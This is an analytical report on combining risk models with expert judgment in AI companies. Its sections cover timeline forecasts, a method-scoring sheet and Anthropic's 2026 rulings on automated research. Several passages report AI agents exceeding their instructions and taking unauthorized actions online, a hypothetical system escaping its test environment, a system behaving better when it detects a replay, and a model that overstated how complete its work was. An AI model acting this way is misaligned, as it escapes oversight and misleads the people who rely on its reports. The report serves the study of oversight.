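weight on the model = (e² − r × m × e) / (m² + e² − 2 × r × m × e)

Here m is the standard error of the model's estimate, e is the standard error of the experts' estimate, and r is the correlation between their errors. The experts' estimate gets the rest of the weight. The rule minimizes the expected squared error if neither source is systematically too high or too low.

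Suppose the model estimates a risk at 1% and the experts estimate it at 10%. Small probabilities are easier to handle as powers of ten, so these become −2 and −1. Suppose also that the model has a standard error of 1.0 on this scale, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the truth lies within a factor of 10 of its estimate. The experts have a standard error of 0.5, or a factor of about 3. If the errors are independent, the model gets a weight of 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. The combined estimate is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.2, or 6.3%.

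| Correlation between errors | Weight on the model | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6.3% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.7 | −18% | 15% |

The 15% in the last row is higher than either source's figure. This follows from assuming that both sources err in the same direction and that the model errs further. Companies won't know the correlation well enough to rely on this result, so they should set any negative weight to zero.

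The combined figure of 6.3% is a median, so the true chance is as likely to be above it as below it. If the errors are independent, the 90% range runs from about 1% to 34%. That range extends much further above the median than below it, so the mean is higher, about 11%. A company deciding how much to spend should use the mean.

The formula also doesn't provide the standard errors, which for rare harms are judgments too. If the experts are overconfident and their true standard error is 1.0, the model and the experts should get equal weight, and the combined estimate drops to 3.2%. If the company has swapped the two standard errors, the combined estimate should be 1.6%. A manager who wants a low figure can get one by declaring the experts unreliable, so staff should set the standard errors before they see the estimates.

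The company can use the standard errors to check whether the gap is larger than expected. With independent errors of 1.0 and 0.5, the two estimates should typically differ by a factor of about 13, so a tenfold gap is unremarkable. If the model had given 0.01% instead, the gap would be a factor of 1,000, which should happen less than 1% of the time. A gap that large would probably mean that at least one source is less accurate than assumed or that the estimates are for different questions, and the company should go back to looking for the cause.

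### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take explicit estimates of expected value literally, even when the estimates are unbiased. Any estimate contains error, so people should combine it with their prior, meaning what they had reason to believe before they saw it. The calculation is the same as the one above, except that it uses the prior as the second source and assumes the errors are independent.

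Suppose most safeguards prevent around $10 million of harm a year, with a standard error of 0.5 on the power-of-ten scale, and an analyst estimates that a new one would prevent $1 billion. If her estimate is as precise as the prior, the company should expect about $100 million. If it is a rough guess with a standard error of 1.5, the company should expect about $16 million.

Karnofsky concluded that a more extravagant claim can justify a smaller change in belief. If the prior is centered on zero with a standard error of 1, and each estimate's standard error is as large as the estimate itself, an estimate of 1 moves the answer to 0.5, but an estimate of 10 moves it only to 0.1. On this reasoning, nobody has to give their wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward for it.

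A related problem arises when choosing among several options. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option with the best estimate will usually turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate was unbiased, because a lucky error probably helped it look best. Suppose a company compares ten release plans that all carry a 1% risk, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.3 on a base-10 log scale. The company will choose the plan with the lowest estimate, which will typically be about 0.35%.

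Karnofsky extended the argument in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess on each and accepts the conclusion they lead to. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits the weight of any uncertain one. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another then gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as important. Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for final decisions because an error in one perspective can't determine the result.

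Both arguments have good replies. The adjustment needs a prior, and Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) objects that this replaces a hard problem with a harder one. An organization with long records of its predictions and their outcomes can work out how far to discount a new estimate, but most organizations facing unusual decisions have no such records. A company could base the prior on its earlier, harmless AI systems, but a much more capable system may not resemble them.

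The result about extravagant claims also depends on a bell-shaped prior, which makes very large values almost impossible. Losses from cyberattacks and many other disasters don't follow a bell curve, because a few events cause much of the damage. With a prior that allows for such events, a larger estimate can justify more concern. Capping the influence of uncertain arguments can similarly lead to giving serious AI risks too little weight, because the arguments that warn of catastrophe will often be the uncertain ones.

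Another reply is that Karnofsky has described a better model, not an alternative to models. An analyst can give a shaky estimate a wider range and, if several perspectives matter, include them all with stated weights that other people can dispute.

The most serious objection to a company adjusting by overall impression is that it can hide motivated reasoning. An executive who stands to gain from a release can accept every input to a model, reject its conclusion as "too uncertain", and never say which step is wrong. Karnofsky conceded that sequence thinking makes people's assumptions more transparent. He also observed in the GiveWell essay that people who rely on sequence thinking often understand an unfamiliar subject less well at first but more deeply in the end.

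His arguments are therefore a good reason to distrust a single calculation, especially one that favors the option the company already prefers, but anyone who changes the result should still have to explain the change.

### A public dispute over AI timelines

One group has published both a model and its own judgment of when AI will automate its own development, which shows how the two can interact. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, although its median forecasts were later. A simulation behind the scenario estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", partly by extending the trend in METR's time horizons.

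titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the simulation. The writer, a computational physicist, objected above all to an assumption that the trend might speed up in a particular way, with each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon then becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it started. The table shows what the assumption does to the wait for a time horizon of one working month (167 hours):

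| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 months | 24 months |
| 1 minute | 60 months | 34 months |

Under the second assumption, AI systems that start out 60 times less capable arrive only ten months later. The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which the forecasters chose, and much less on what AI could already do.

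Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, revised the simulation in June 2025, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Other readers accepted much of the critique but not its conclusion. *The practical value of flawed models* says its author had already set the chance of this accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the simulation, but still defends using such models. Anyone who rejects them still has to plan around some date, and will probably get it from a model that nobody has written down. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

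In December 2025, the forecasters' organization, AI Futures Project, published a replacement, *AI Futures Model* (2025). It predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the organization's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

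New measurements explain part of that shift, since METR's time horizons were growing faster than before. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months, but the equations provide no evidence for the impression behind it.

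The August 2026 update from AI Futures Project makes the role of judgment even easier to see, because it includes a model with only three inputs. They are the factor by which AI speeds up coding today (S), the time that S − 1 takes to double (D), and the speedup at which an automated coder exists, which Kokotajlo put at 20:

months to wait = D × log₂[(20 − 1) / (S − 1)]

| Speedup now | Doubling time | Source of the changed input | Automated coder arrives |
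|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | none: Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | trend in surveys of Anthropic's staff | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's experiment | April 2030 |

The dates span more than two and a half years, and nobody has to dispute the equation to get from one to another.

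The full model used time horizons, coding speedups and company revenue as three separate starting points, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he had guessed the inputs to all three. The forecasters admitted that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results first, though Lifland looked at the simple model's results before choosing his inputs. Since the makers' opinion already influenced the model's inputs, averaging the model's date with that opinion would partly count it twice.

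Each forecaster then adjusted the model's output and wrote down why:

| Forecast | From the equations | After the forecaster's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland in 2025: superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030, in case the model had unknown flaws |
| Kokotajlo in August 2026: automated coder | the model's date | one month earlier, because events were tracking *AI 2027* |
| Brendan Halstead in August 2026: automated coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60%, because the model seemed too confident |

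### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

The scenario has held up better than many of its critics expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on its numerical predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by August their organization put the figure at 70% to 90%. Some predictions had failed by then, including one that China would merge its AI projects. This record doesn't answer titotal's objection, since a forecast can come close even if the curve behind it had no good justification.

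New evidence surprised the forecasters in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

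Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even their fastest model-based forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by then at under 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

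The forecasters' simple extrapolations put this milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also reran the full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. These futures had a very low probability in the model, so the result depends on METR's estimate and on a part of the model that few simulations reach. The forecasters have several possible explanations for the model's failure but no firm conclusion. After looking at all these results, they judge that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027.

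Lifland's 2025 override shows how hard it is to score such judgments early. In August 2026, he was glad to have chosen 2030 over the model's December 2028 because 2030 looked more accurate to him. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, both dates will have been too late, and his will have been further off. Adding time for unknown flaws felt cautious to him, but it could lead a company to prepare for a danger two years late. Most of the forecasters Todd scored also erred by forecasting too late, although he found the leaders of AI companies a little too optimistic.

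### A procedure for overrides

A company should let people override a model, because broken legs exist, but it should make them leave a record. The following procedure would take an hour or two for a release decision and less than a minute for a misuse alert:

1. Staff save the model's figure and the experts' figure before either side sees the other's, and nobody edits them afterwards.
2. Whoever wants an override writes down a reason that a colleague could check. "The system gained internet access on May 3" is such a reason, and "the model feels too pessimistic" is not.
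3. She states the size of the change, for instance from 1% to 4%. The modelers try to reproduce it by changing the input she disputes. If the corrected model gives only 2%, the record shows that the rest of the change is her judgment.
4. If she distrusts the model as a whole and can't say where it is wrong, she widens its range and leaves the central figure alone. For a small probability, a wider range usually raises the mean, so general doubt about a model can't become an excuse for weaker safeguards.
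5. If the override lowers the estimated risk, someone who gains nothing from the release has to approve it.
6. The record names a date and an observable result for scoring both the original figure and the changed one. For an alert, this could be an investigator's finding within a month. For a release, it could be whether outside testers get around the safeguards within 30 days.

Staff should also use an event in the world as the result in the last step, because a forecaster's later opinion can change again, as Lifland's did. After scoring 50 or so overrides of the same kind, the company can compare the accuracy of the original figures with that of the overrides. If the original figures were more accurate, it should allow further overrides only for facts that someone has verified.

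## Scoring a decision to choose its method

A company can choose a method on a single page by describing the decision, scoring six features of the task and picking a method whose requirements the scores meet. The scoring sheet below is new, but it takes the idea of scoring tasks from Hammond's task index and most of its features from the evidence on feedback, overlap and decomposition. The cutoffs are judgments, and no study has validated the sheet on AI decisions.

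No published study appears to apply cognitive continuum theory to decisions about AI risk. The nearest work on AI, *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024), proposes using the theory to rate the interfaces people use to work with automated systems.

There are closer precedents in management and law. Besides Dhami and Thomson's advice to management researchers, there is *Antecedents of Effective Decision Making*, which links managers' effectiveness to how well they adapt their thinking to the task. *Quasirational models of sentencing* (Dhami, Belton and Goodman-Delahunty, 2015) compares how courts in Australia, the United States, and England and Wales decide sentences. All three systems mix intuition with analysis, in different proportions, and the best mixture is probably the one that suits the task. But a prison sentence has no true value to check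 it against, so the comparison can't show which mixture is most accurate. Rulings on capability thresholds have much the same problem.

### The one-page procedure

1. Staff write down the decision, the deadline and the cost of each kind of error.
2. Two people score the task separately, before anyone has estimated the risk. Otherwise a manager could choose the scores that lead to a convenient method.
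3. Each scorer goes down the list of methods and stops at the first one whose requirements the scores meet. If the two scorers reach different methods, the company uses the one lower on the list, which demands less of the evidence.
4. Staff write down what evidence would change a score, and a date on which they will look for it.

The costs in step 1 determine how likely a danger must be before the company acts. Suppose that pausing a training run for three days costs $6 million, and carrying on would cost $600 million if the system is really trying to escape its test environment. If the pause would prevent the loss, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real escape attempt is above 1% (6 / 600). A method that can't distinguish 5% from 20% is good enough for this decision, because both are above 1%.

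Deciding how bad each error would be is a question of values, so specialists in hacking have no special authority over it. A similar confusion arose in the 1970s, when the Denver police wanted new bullets that were better at stopping an armed suspect, critics objected that they caused worse injuries, and both sides asked ballistics experts to support the bullet they favored. Hammond and Leonard Adelman found out which effects mattered to policy makers and asked the experts only to rate each bullet on those effects. They gave the effects equal weight and found a bullet that was better at stopping suspects than the old one and less likely to injure people. The police and the city council accepted it. In the same way, an AI company's board can decide how bad each error would be while its specialists estimate the probabilities.

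| Feature | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | few outcomes or none | outcomes for some cases, or after long delays | prompt outcomes for hundreds of cases, including dismissed ones |
| Cue overlap | cues mostly unrelated | some cues rise and fall together | most cues rise and fall together |
| Decomposability | nobody can list the steps to harm | specialists can list the steps but must guess at many | specialists can estimate the steps better than the total, and know how to recombine them |
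| Measurability | mostly impressions | some important cues on record | nearly all important cues on record, with a known direction |
| Time for each case | minutes or hours | days | weeks or more |
| Similarity to the past | new cases may be unlike any before | cases change gradually | cases stay much the same |

The methods, in the order in which to try them, are:

| Method | Required scores |
|---|---|
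| Simple index that adds up cues | measurability 2; feedback, overlap and similarity at least 1; only for decisions that need a ranking |
| Formal model built from steps | decomposability and time 2; measurability and similarity at least 1 |
| Structured judgment | time at least 1, and either decomposability at least 1 or both feedback and similarity at least 1 |
| One expert's intuition | feedback 2; similarity at least 1 |
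| Safety margins, reversible steps and delay | none |

A simple index is a basic formal model. It requires some feedback because a company can't check whether the index predicts harm without outcomes to compare it against. One expert's intuition comes after structured judgment because the average of several experienced people's judgments is usually more accurate than one person's. In practice, this limits intuition to decisions that people must make within minutes or hours, such as a fire commander's.

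Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, criticize industry for relying heavily on subjective judgment to assess AI risks. Scoring with the sheet still takes judgment, since somebody has to decide whether a task deserves a 1 or a 2. But two people who disagree about a method can use the sheet to find which score they disagree on.

### Five decisions

| Decision | Feedback | Overlap | Decomposability | Measurability | Time | Similarity | Method |
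|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage a misuse alert | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | simple index |
| Size cyber safeguards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | formal model |
| Rule on a capability threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | structured judgment |
| Halt a training run after a strange result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | safety margins |
| Divide a safety research budget | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | structured judgment |

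**Misuse alerts.** An analyst has about a minute for each alert, but software can add up the warning signs instantly once someone has written the rule. In a study by Hammond and colleagues, highway engineers took 64 seconds on average to rate a road from film, or about 43 minutes for all 40 roads. Most of the engineers needed only a little longer, 51 minutes on average, to write a formula that would work for any number of roads. The feedback score of 1 assumes that the company investigates a sample of the alerts its analysts dismiss. Analysts would still read the conversations and could override the rule when they have verified a fact that it leaves out.

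**Cyber safeguards.** Specialists can list the steps of a ransomware attack and have police and industry records for several of them. The company also needs an estimate of the amount of harm, which an index can't supply. Feedback scores 0 because attacks the safeguards prevent leave little trace.

**Capability thresholds.** The committee has weeks to decide and many test results, but it has to guess at much of the path from those results to harm. Similarity scores 0 because the new system may be able to do things that no earlier system could. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, so the committee can't rely on one to make up for the lack of precedent. The decomposability score is for cyberattack. It would be 0 for loss of control, so a company may need different methods for two thresholds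 it applies to the same system.

**Halting a training run.** Suppose a system in training uses a password that nobody gave it. The logs show what it did but not why, and the engineer on duty has minutes to respond. She has only this one event to go on, and nobody has seen many like it. A decision with these scores is best made by a stopping rule that the company wrote beforehand.

Companies do face this decision. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted training in late September 2026, for the second time in three months. Its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, and in one case had posted public information elsewhere on the internet. The incidents dated from the summer, so a stopping rule also needs monitoring that detects such behavior promptly.

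A company should write the rule even if it doesn't expect to use it. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company later temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, after agents in test environments took unauthorized actions on the internet.

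**Research budgets.** A company can split a project's value into the size of the problem, the chance of success and how much the work would add to what others are doing. It will have to guess at all three, and years may pass before anyone knows whether the research reduced a risk. A panel could start from Saeri and colleagues' ranking of risks, which draws on 272 experts. All the data are published, so the panel could check whether the order changes when it counts only experts from certain fields. Since the top of that ranking is uncertain, the company could commit 70% of the money now and hold back 30% until it sees early results.

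Hammond and colleagues added up their scores, so a high score on one property could make up for a low score on another. That was reasonable for predicting where people's thinking would fall on a single scale, but it wouldn't work for choosing a method, because extra weeks don't help a modeler who doesn't know the steps that lead to harm. The misuse alert and the cyber safeguards both total 7, yet they need different methods.

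### Which recommendations are fragile

Raising or lowering one score by one point gives 42 possible changes to the table of decisions. Nine of them lead to a different method:

| Decision | One-point changes that matter | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse alert | lower feedback, measurability or similarity | safety margins |
| Cyber safeguards | lower decomposability, measurability, time or similarity | structured judgment |
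| Capability threshold | lower decomposability | safety margins |
| Training run | none | – |
| Research budget | lower decomposability | safety margins |

The choice of a formal model for cyber safeguards is the easiest to overturn, and its similarity score is the most doubtful. AI systems' hacking ability advanced so fast during 2026 that the inputs to published models were obsolete within a year. A company that lowers this score to 0 should ask a panel to estimate the total harm. It can still use the formal model to compare safeguards, because errors that affect all the estimates matter less in a comparison.

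The index for misuse alerts is also fragile, but the company can help keep it working. If the company stops investigating dismissed alerts, feedback falls to 0 and nobody can tell whether the index still works. The savings would be small compared with the loss of the method. If criminals suddenly change their tactics, similarity falls to 0. Analysts should then restrict doubtful accounts until investigators have resolved enough new cases to rebuild the index.

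All nine changes lower a score. No single one-point improvement leads to a different method, so a company that wants a formal model for a capability threshold needs both better estimates of the steps to harm and a new system similar enough to earlier ones for those estimates to apply.

A one-point change in the overlap score never matters. For the alert, only a drop from 2 to 0 matters, because an index could then hide a single alarming sign.

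A stable recommendation isn't necessarily a good one. For halting a training run, the recommendation remains safety margins after any one-point change in a score, but only because the task fails nearly every requirement. The cutoffs are also open to dispute. If a simple index required a feedback score of 2, the recommendation for triage would be safety margins too.

Research on intelligence analysis suggests a way to begin testing the scoring sheet. *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide* (Dhami and Careless, 2021) describes a guide for intelligence analysts, who often don't work through their tasks in a logical order. Content validation checks whether a guide covers the right things, but cannot show that people who use it reach better answers. A company could first ask ten employees to score the same 30 past decisions and see how often they arrive at the same method.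 It could then take tasks with known outcomes, such as resolved alerts and trials on practice networks, and try every method on each. The sheet would be useful if it picked the most accurate method more often than a policy of always convening a panel.

### Combinations the theory leaves open

Hammond and colleagues admitted in 1984 that nobody knew whether any single task property was essential for inducing a particular way of thinking. Their theory therefore gives little guidance when a task's properties favor different ways of thinking. It also does not cover feedback, because their list of properties applies only to tasks without it.

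The conflict is easiest to resolve when a task has both good feedback and well-understood steps. There is then some reason to trust both the experts and the formal model, so the company should use both. In 1990, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch compared managers' forecasts with those of statistical models on five business forecasting tasks, and found that a plain average of the two was more accurate than either alone. The average combined the models' consistency with the managers' knowledge of things the models left out.

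The choice is harder when experts have an excellent record but the cases they judge have changed. Suppose analysts have correctly judged thousands of alerts about human criminals, and then AI agents begin to open accounts. The analysts' record covers only human criminals. The company should plant test cases involving AI agents and start a new record, instead of assuming that the analysts' skill carries over or has vanished.

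The hardest case is a task that provides no feedback and that nobody can break into parts, such as judging whether a system would escape human control. Hammond's list puts this task near the intuitive end because it has an uncertain criterion and no organizing principle. But experts have had no chance to learn which cues matter. A formal model would multiply guesses, and a panel would average them. The company can't get a trustworthy probability from any of these methods, so it has to choose actions that are acceptable over a wide range of probabilities.

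### Acting when no method is reliable

The company should first record how little it knows, which a single probability can't show. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a Georgetown University think tank, recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that a harm will occur and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. Analysts can turn the answers into two figures: belief, the share of the total weight that supports the harm occurring, and plausibility, the share that doesn't count against it.

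Suppose an expert assigns 10% to evidence that a system would escape control and 30% to evidence that it wouldn't, and leaves 60% unassigned because she doesn't know. Belief is then 10% and plausibility is 70%. A colleague with ample evidence might assign 40% for and 60% against, which makes belief and plausibility both 40%. If each had to give a single number, both might say 40%, although the first expert knows far less. Her range of 10% to 70% may also be wrong, because she made these judgments without feedback.

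The range can still settle some decisions. In the earlier example, a three-day pause was worthwhile if the chance of a real escape attempt was above 1%. Both 10% and 70% are above that, so the company should pause. But if abandoning the system is worthwhile only above 50%, the range includes values on both sides of the cutoff, so the company should put off that decision and look for a step it can reverse.

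A company can build in a safety margin by requiring strong safeguards well before a system reaches the level it considers dangerous. If it would worry about a system that completes 50% of the tasks in a hacking test, it might require the safeguards starting at 30%. Results from earlier systems can help it set the margin. If outside testers with better tools have raised those systems' scores by up to 15 points, a margin of less than 15 points is too small.

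**Reversible steps.** The company might give a new system to 1% of its customers for two weeks, then to 10%, and then to everyone. If harm grows in proportion to use, a problem that appears in the first stage will do about a hundredth of the damage it would have done after a full release. Some harms don't grow that way, since one customer may be enough to carry out a devastating attack. A company also can't withdraw copies of a system it has published for anyone to download.

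**Delay.** Waiting is useful if the company will learn or build something in the meantime. Suppose a month's delay costs $20 million and would let engineers add a safeguard that prevents a $1 billion loss. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 2%. If the engineers have nothing to build and the testers have no new test to run, the company will lose $20 million and face the same choice a month later.

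Every delay therefore needs an end condition that other people can check. OpenAI told reporters in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, according to Condon. That makes the company's own confidence the test. A more exact condition would be that the agents complete 1,000 replays of the tasks that led to the incidents without exceeding their instructions. If the replays are independent, a clean result would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on those tasks is below about 0.3%. It would not rule out new kinds of misbehavior, or a system that detects a replay and behaves better during it.

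Caution also has drawbacks. Security teams go without a tool for finding flaws while a release waits, and if a stopping rule halts training every week, engineers will press to loosen it. Nearly every new AI system is unprecedented in some respect, so a company that waited for certainty would never release anything. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, so it will have more cases to learn from. If it records what triggered each pause, what investigators found and what harm the pause did, it can drop triggers that have produced only false alarms and add ones for incidents the rule missed.

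When the company can neither undo a step nor learn more by waiting, the decision depends on how much possible harm is acceptable in return for the benefits. Its executives should not set that limit alone, because the company would keep most of the profit from a release while people outside it would bear most of the loss from a catastrophe.

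## A worked case: deciding whether an AI system can automate AI research

Throughout 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its newest AI systems had reached a capability threshold, the ability to automate AI research. A company whose AI systems do its research might improve those systems faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic repeatedly ruled that its systems were below the threshold, relying mainly on its own researchers' judgment. By November, outside evaluators thought the systems Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the threshold.

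Under Anthropic's September wording of the rule, AI crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it has dramatically accelerated AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes what has counted as dramatic since July. Progress must be at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than other causes, such as more computing power.

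### The survey of 16 staff

By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored near the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of independent work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

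Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the system on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its scale. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a researcher who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. This scale is too coarse if the company should act on a small probability. In a hypothetical example, extra precautions cost $5 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if the system has crossed the threshold. They are worth taking if the chance is above 5%, but the survey's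 answers can't distinguish 5% from 45%.

The survey's wording may also have led staff to give lower answers. Its title named the safety level at stake, and its opening line described their answers as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also worried about the follow-up messages, since staff might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But a one-sided follow-up can distort the count even without pressure. If four people misread the question, and two answer too high and two too low, messaging only those with high answers corrects only the errors that made the system look dangerous.

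The sample was also small. If the 16 had been chosen at random, their first answers would be consistent with about 14% to 56% of the company's researchers not answering "unlikely".

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that the system had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had to decide before the release, so it couldn't have used evidence from public use.

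METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, progress could accelerate enormously even with people still choosing the research direction.

### Four times as productive, less than twice as fast

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, it asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with the system than with no AI. The average answer was about four times, but Anthropic estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast. METR suspects that the staff overestimated their gains, as the programmers in its 2025 trial had. In the first weeks of use, some Anthropic staff had also credited Mythos Preview with large gains that did not hold up.

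Even accurate answers to this question would not reveal the overall pace. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s / k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | If AI makes it 4 times as fast | If AI makes it 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 67% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.7 |

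If half the time goes to waiting for training runs, for example, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace. A fourfold gain for individual researchers is therefore compatible with Anthropic's estimate for the company if AI speeds up less than two thirds of the work. The last column uses a figure from October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls that month, Anthropic's staff said its best internal system made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. To estimate the company's pace from such answers, Anthropic would also have to measure how much of its work AI does not speed up.

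Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier system. The system had improved faster than the previous trend, which Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI speeding up research. Anthropic placed it below the threshold mainly because researchers had used it extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgment was hard to explain to outsiders.

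### Daily use, a trend line and CoBench

Anthropic judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 was still well below its human engineers and reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. By the time it ruled on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it had several kinds of evidence.

**Daily use.** Anthropic again called its researchers' experience the most significant factor. They had collected cases in which Mythos 5.1 did worse than a skilled colleague would have. It stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, ignored important instructions and kept trying actions that weren't working.

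On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos 5.1 was about as far above the old trend line as other recent systems. Anthropic inferred that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and had not sped up later progress.

Anthropic built the **CoBench** test from technical problems its engineers had solved. The AI system receives the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they were at an earlier date, and has to find the cause of the problem. An AI grader then compares its answer with the cause the engineers found. In August, Anthropic wrote that a system able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

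CoBench avoids two of the survey's faults, because it has known answers and Anthropic published the 85% bar before it ruled on Mythos 5.1. A score below 85% is evidence that a model cannot fully replace researchers, but a higher score would not show that it can, because researchers also have to decide which problems are worth studying.

The test results and the staff's impressions differed on one point. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff generally thought it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that it scored lower because it made shorter investigations than its budget allowed. The company could check this explanation by requiring longer investigations and rerunning the test, which makes it a much better reason to discount the score than a general feeling that the score is wrong.

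METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. METR concluded that the system probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It reasoned that such projects require foresight and judgment because feedback is often scarce or expensive, and that Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level in both skills.

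METR's finding supports Anthropic's ruling but is not fully independent of it. METR noted that the weakness in judgment it saw matched the impressions of the researcher it interviewed, so part of its evidence came from the same staff whose impressions Anthropic relied on. METR also said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own threshold.

### When progress reached twice the old pace

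Evidence against the rulings came from measuring Anthropic's pace of research instead of its systems' abilities. Anthropic said in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate of the speedup was a factor just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

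METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July systems posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning. A company can therefore judge the risk correctly and still misjudge whether its systems have crossed a warning threshold.

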